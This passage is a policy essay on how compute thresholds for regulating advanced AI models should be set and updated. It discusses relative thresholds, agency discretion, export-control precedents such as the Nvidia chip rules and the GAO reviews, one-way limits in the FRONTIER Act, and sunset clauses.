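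California's yearly review is as frequent as Goodman and colleagues recommended, but the legislature still has to act on the review's advice. The Institute for Law & AI supports periodic reviews but warns that American agencies often treat them as a formality. To be useful, the California review should report both how many models exceed 10^26 operations and the least compute now needed to train a dangerous model.

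The idea of a relative threshold dates back to at least 1991, when an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and discussed indexing them. Kumar and Manning describe a version for AI in which the regulator would reset the threshold every few months based on the largest model at the time. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it could exempt a dangerous model because a competitor had trained a bigger one. Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly as much compute as today's threshold. If the largest training run grows fourfold over the next year and efficiency triples, the threshold will then be 12 times the compute the capability needs.

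Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their largest models, so the regulator might not know where to set a threshold relative to those models. A relative threshold makes most sense for deciding which models officials examine first, but it is a poor way to decide when a developer may stop guarding its weights.

Agencies can act quickly when they have discretion. After the commerce department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department announced a rule covering the modified chips, which took effect in less than a week. The delay came earlier, while the department was deciding to act and the modified chips were on sale.

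Discretion also leaves officials open to pressure from the companies they regulate, as the 2002 increase for Itanium servers shows. Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring a justification for each increase, but GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, and the increases took effect anyway. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any further change. An AI law could likewise make a new threshold valid only once the agency has published its evidence on both bounds.

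The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering its thresholds would limit officials' discretion in a different way. They could raise the thresholds as the number of models grows, but not lower them as efficiency improves. A one-way rule was less of a problem for computer exports, where almost all the pressure was to raise thresholds.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but the rule may lapse even if most of them support it, as the chemical security programme did in 2023. It would be safer to let only the threshold expire and keep the duties in force. A law could halve a notification threshold each year unless the regulator publishes evidence for a different figure. If the regulator did nothing, more developers would have to submit notifications, which takes little effort.
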